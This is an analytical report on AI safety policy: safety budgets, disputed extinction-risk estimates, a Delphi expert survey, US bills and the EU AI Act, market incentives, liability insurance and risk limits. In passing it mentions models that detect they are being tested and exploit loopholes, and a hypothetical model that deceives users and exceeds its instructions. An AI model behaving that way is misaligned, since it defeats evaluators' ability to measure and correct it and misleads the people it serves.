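The most useful measurement would be how much danger a given amount of safety work removes. Researchers could give several teams the same flawed model and different amounts of money and computing power to fix it. Independent testers would count the remaining failures and check whether the same fixes worked on a more capable model. If ten times the budget removed few extra failures, or if the fixes stopped working on the next model, spending several per cent of GDP would be very hard to justify. The experiment would measure ordinary failures rather than the chance of extinction, but it would provide some evidence about effectiveness, which is now a pure guess.

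Repeating the same tests on each new generation of models would show how fast safety is improving. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch at once if progress is 1% a year, but to wait more than nine years if it is 10%. Researchers could also record how quickly they fix problems before and after a new model is complete. If they don't fix problems faster once the model is complete, there is less reason to rush to build it and then pause at the end.

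Jones's halved death rates and Bostrom's 1,400-year lives are still assumptions. Evidence from medicine would help show how much people lose if AI is delayed. If AI-designed treatments start to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease in large trials, the case for accepting more risk becomes stronger, but if those treatments work without more powerful AI, people can wait longer for it.

Surveys in many countries could test Häggström's guess about what people want by asking respondents what risk of their own death they would accept for a much longer life, and then what risk of human extinction they would accept for the same reward. If they would accept a much smaller risk of extinction than of their own death, then adding up individual values of life understates how much protection people want.

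## How governments and companies judge AI protection in practice

The leading AI developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide on safeguards, and nobody who makes such decisions today appears to rely on calculations like Jones's or Bostrom's. Under a capability threshold, a company promises to add certain safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025. Most of these plans are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of them legally required.

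A threshold lets a company act without estimating how likely a disaster is or what preventing it would be worth. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Cost still matters, but less visibly, because the company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and can choose ones it can afford. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The tests have become less reliable too, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

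### How much anyone spends

The leading AI developers don't publish audited safety budgets, and much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful to customers. A company that trains its model to follow instructions more reliably could count the whole cost as safety spending or none of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by researchers from around the world, urges policymakers to set up better reporting by developers, which could help show how much they spend on safety.

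Known AI safety budgets outside the companies are small. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded government bodies of its kind, had about £66m (nearly $90m) a year in 2025. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, offered about $40m for technical safety research that year. Together, these two budgets equal about 0.03% of the roughly $400bn that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested in 2025, mostly in data centres.

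This percentage is a poor measure of the world's effort because it leaves out what developers spend on making their own models safe, which is probably the largest part. It also compares safety work with data centres that run plenty of ordinary software. Company promises are not a reliable guide to what developers spend. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share.

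Whether the world spends too little on AI protection depends on the benchmark. Jones thought $100bn a year was easy to justify for the United States alone. That is more than 700 times the two known budgets combined, and developers would have to be spending an implausible amount on safety to make up the difference. If the benchmark is a few billion dollars a year, outsiders can't tell whether spending falls short.

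### Acting without agreed probabilities

A cost-benefit analysis needs a probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can supply one good enough for public policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes among similar drivers. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen, because they understand the physics. There are no past cases of human extinction from AI and no comparable theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

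Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less and another quarter said 12% or more. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Track records can't show which forecasters to believe about very unlikely dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But if the probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two disagree about only 1% of the events, and their average scores on a common scoring rule differ by around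 0.0001 points. Each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before anyone could distinguish that gap from luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They warn that in a cost-benefit analysis, even a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

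Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the risk estimates is largely convincing, but their policy advice doesn't follow from it. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low. A rule that every policy must be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible is itself a cost-benefit test, one that assumes the probability of extinction is close to zero. It would reject a cheap measure whose only purpose was to prevent extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the rule on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good reason to demand more evidence before banning a technology, but a much weaker reason to refuse to fund research, because funding research restricts nobody.

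The range of estimates also matters less for modest measures than for drastic ones. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median is about 1 in 2,000 per decade and the AI experts' is about 1 in 260. Jones's $100bn breaks even if it reduces each American's chance of death by 1 in 34,000, so it would have to remove about 6% of the risk the superforecasters expect over a decade, or less than 1% of the risk the experts expect. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ eightfold could still agree to spend the money, if each thought it would reduce the risk by the required share.

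Kapoor and Narayanan have since argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that governments should instead pursue resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and governments could help hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. They think restrictions on releasing models would gain only a few months, because freely available models follow the leading ones closely. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had an advantage that AI policy lacks, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get.

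Wildavsky made a similar case for resilience in 1988, and it has the same weakness here. Better software and DNA screening help against attacks that society can survive and learn from, but do little against a permanent loss of control over AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that a few months may be worth having if defenders use them well.

One explanation for why governments neglect resilience is political. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. Restricting a handful of companies may need only a presidential order, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. If this explanation is right, governments choose protections partly by how easy they are to order, and a better cost-benefit analysis would not change that.

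In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt to it more slowly. They call resilience the most neglected defence and consider alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, only one part of a broad portfolio. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can automate AI research, so that society gets early warning. This plan is consistent with their earlier essay, which favoured forecasts of measurable progress over forecasts of extinction.

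Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first mistake is easier to correct, since Congress can repeal a useless reporting rule, even if slowly, but can't reverse a catastrophe. The dilemma is therefore mildest for measures that are cheap, easy to withdraw and likely to produce evidence, and most severe for expensive restrictions that are hard to lift.

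### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

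The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
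| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigation, five remained above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because "catastrophic" covers a very wide range. It means more than a million deaths, more than $100bn of financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. At $10m a life, a million deaths are a loss of $10tn, or 100 times the financial threshold. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people as global catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10bn, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

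The percentages can't be added together either. With mitigation, 24 risks at 5% each would already sum to 120%, which is impossible for a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one led to a catastrophe would be about 71%. But they overlap a great deal. For example, an AI system that helped terrorists make a virus could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe arose from the same few events, the combined chance could be as low as 12%, the highest single figure. The experts did not estimate the combined chance, and their answers don't contain enough information to calculate it.

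The estimates may also be too high. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, and specialists in a danger may exaggerate it. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although their definitions were much stricter, requiring hundreds of millions of deaths.

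In the study's second scenario, mitigation lowers the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $10bn if the catastrophe is a $100bn loss, and about $1tn if it is a million deaths. But the survey didn't specify any measures or budget, and it described the efforts as cost-effective from the start, so the answers can't show which measures would pass a cost-benefit analysis. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked dangers without examining the cost of reducing them.

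### Cost in AI law

For much of 2025 and early 2026, the American government's main worry about AI law was the burden on companies. It opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models because it feared that too many rules would slow development, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Differing state rules do burden companies, which may have to report the same facts in several forms, but a full cost-benefit analysis would also include the harm those laws might prevent.

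Opinion in Washington shifted after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. Even so, a bipartisan draft bill in June would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, the sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

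By December, that approach had lost support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
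| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Notable feature | The least prescriptive of the three | Makes the administration's current practice formal | Makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties |

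The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with backers from both parties, though only one is a Republican. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is how long AI takes to overtake the best human experts in Gan's starting case.

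Under all three bills, officials would block models because they were dangerous, without having to show that the danger outweighed the cost. But the new regulator might still have to weigh costs when it wrote detailed rules. An agency in the Commerce Department would have to prepare a cost-benefit analysis of any major regulation and comply with the cap on regulatory costs, unless Congress or the White House exempted it. An official would then have to defend a probability of catastrophe, or at least a break-even figure, so the dispute about forecasts would have practical consequences.

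In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it wanted to reduce companies' administrative costs. The delay would not affect the separate duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which have applied to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that Europe has put lower costs ahead of protection against catastrophe.

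### What companies gain from safety

Companies have some commercial reasons to make AI safer without any law. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI makes the firms' work cheaper, but it sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving a customer bad legal advice. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

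a + b/N^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive mistakes are, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how easily the model learns. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of mistakes. Both the developer and the firms can pay for more data, but the developer's training benefits every firm, while a firm's own training benefits only itself.

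Tsoy finds that competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. Suppose a travel agency spends $8m on training and earns an extra $10m, half of which it takes from its rivals. The agency gains $2m, but the industry loses $3m because it has spent $8m to earn an extra $5m. Customers may still be better off, so the spending isn't necessarily too high for society.

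The developer is more likely to spend too little. Spending $60m to save ten firms $10m each would be worthwhile for the industry. But the developer has to negotiate its fees with each firm, and if it could capture only half the savings, it would earn $50m and so wouldn't invest. A minimum safety standard raises investment in the model, though a very strict one could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

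Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday mistakes. The firms care about accidents because they lose customers or pay penalties, and this incentive is weaker for catastrophes. Harm to strangers who aren't customers and can't sue would not affect a firm's profits, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than the developer owns, as in Wiener's laboratory example. Saeri and colleagues describe the same gap. Their experts gave developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, the most responsibility for reducing the risks, but thought users and the public were the most vulnerable.

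A developer may still give up near-term sales for the sake of safety, even in a very competitive market. For example, it might shelve a finished model because tests show that the model deceives users and exceeds its instructions. A company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue might well release it.

But such a model is also a bad product, so the developer might only be protecting its reputation with customers. The decision would be stronger evidence of concern for the public if the model mainly endangered people other than its customers.

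The reaction to Mythos comes closer to that, because hacking mostly harms people other than the customer. After Anthropic's announcement, leading AI companies tightened restrictions on their own models, according to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). But even officials who usually opposed regulation had begun to consider requiring approval for new models, so the companies may have hoped to avoid stricter rules.

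### Estimating losses in advance

Carpenter and colleagues want to adapt a method the US Treasury already uses for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government pays most of the insured losses from a very large attack. Information about the market was patchy until 2015, when Congress required the Treasury to collect specific data, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Each year the Treasury now describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them and the government. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond.

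In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud-computing provider with malware. Insurers work out the claims using the exact location and an assumption about how quickly the cloud service recovers. In an earlier exercise, an attack on nuclear power plants led to losses of more than $240bn. Carpenter and colleagues propose similar exercises for AI disasters.

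The terrorism programme costs $4m to $7m a year. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2m a life, a similar programme for AI would be worthwhile if it saved one life every two years. It could also help before anyone calculated a loss, because people who have to imagine a disaster in detail often notice ways to prevent it.

Insurers in the exercise estimate what the attack would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is, so their answers don't give an expected loss. An official could still use the estimates in a break-even analysis. If an AI disaster would cost $240bn, for example, a safeguard costing $1bn a year would have to reduce the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 240. But the analysis wouldn't settle disagreements about whether that reduction is realistic. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. It could correct inflated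 estimates of the damage, but would do much less to correct inflated probabilities.

Insurers also count what they would pay out, which is less than society would lose. In the Congressional Research Service's lowest estimates, only about 60% of potential customers have terrorism cover. An AI disaster that killed many uninsured people abroad might look fairly cheap by insurers' count. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be far larger than the Treasury's scenarios and could trigger one another, but they think this is a reason to experiment with the method.

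### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory liability insurance would go further, because an insurer has to set a price for the risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil prefers it to letting developers choose their own safety auditors, who have an interest in pleasing their clients, whereas an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the danger.

Insurance could also make protection pass a near-term test. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50bn accident. An insurer would charge at least $50m a year to cover it. If a safeguard costing $10m a year halved the risk, the premium could fall by $25m. The developer would see that saving in the same year's accounts, even though the accident would probably never have happened without the safeguard.

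An insurance premium reflects possible losses only up to the limit of the policy. If the insurance covers $50bn and the developer could cause a $10tn catastrophe, the premium reflects 0.5% of the possible loss. Developers also need to be legally liable, which is one reason the SAFE AI Act's liability rules matter. And insurers need some idea of how often accidents happen. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some ordinary business policies, which suggests that they didn't trust their own estimates. The government could cover the largest losses, as it does for terrorism, but developers would then have less reason to prevent them.

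### Setting a limit on the risk

A government could instead decide how much risk it will tolerate and forbid anything above that level, whatever the cost. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management systems. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to define in advance which risks they will accept.

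The kind of limit matters a great deal, because a limit on each person's risk can permit a high risk of catastrophe. British safety regulators generally regard a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industry may impose on any member of the public. The experts' 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is about 2.5% a year. If such a catastrophe always killed a million people, each of the world's 8 billion people would have about a 1 in 320,000 chance of dying from one each year, well within the British limit. The NRC's limit on individual risk had the same defect.

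A limit on large accidents gives the opposite result. British guidance also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening at a single industrial site is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the world allowed ten AI developers that much risk each, the total would be 1 in 500 a year. The experts' figure is more than 12 times higher, although it also includes catastrophes that would cost money without killing anyone.

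When a risk is below such limits, British regulators still require companies to reduce it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Combining a limit with this cost test prevents a company from using cost-benefit analysis to justify an extreme danger, without making it waste money on trivial ones. However, a strict limit could also forbid an AI system whose medical benefits were greater than its risks.

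A risk limit also requires someone to show that a model is within it, which is no easier than estimating the risk for a cost-benefit analysis. Regulators would probably have to use capability tests instead, and decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. The companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 could not rule out the danger, and they treated that as reason enough to act. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict a model.
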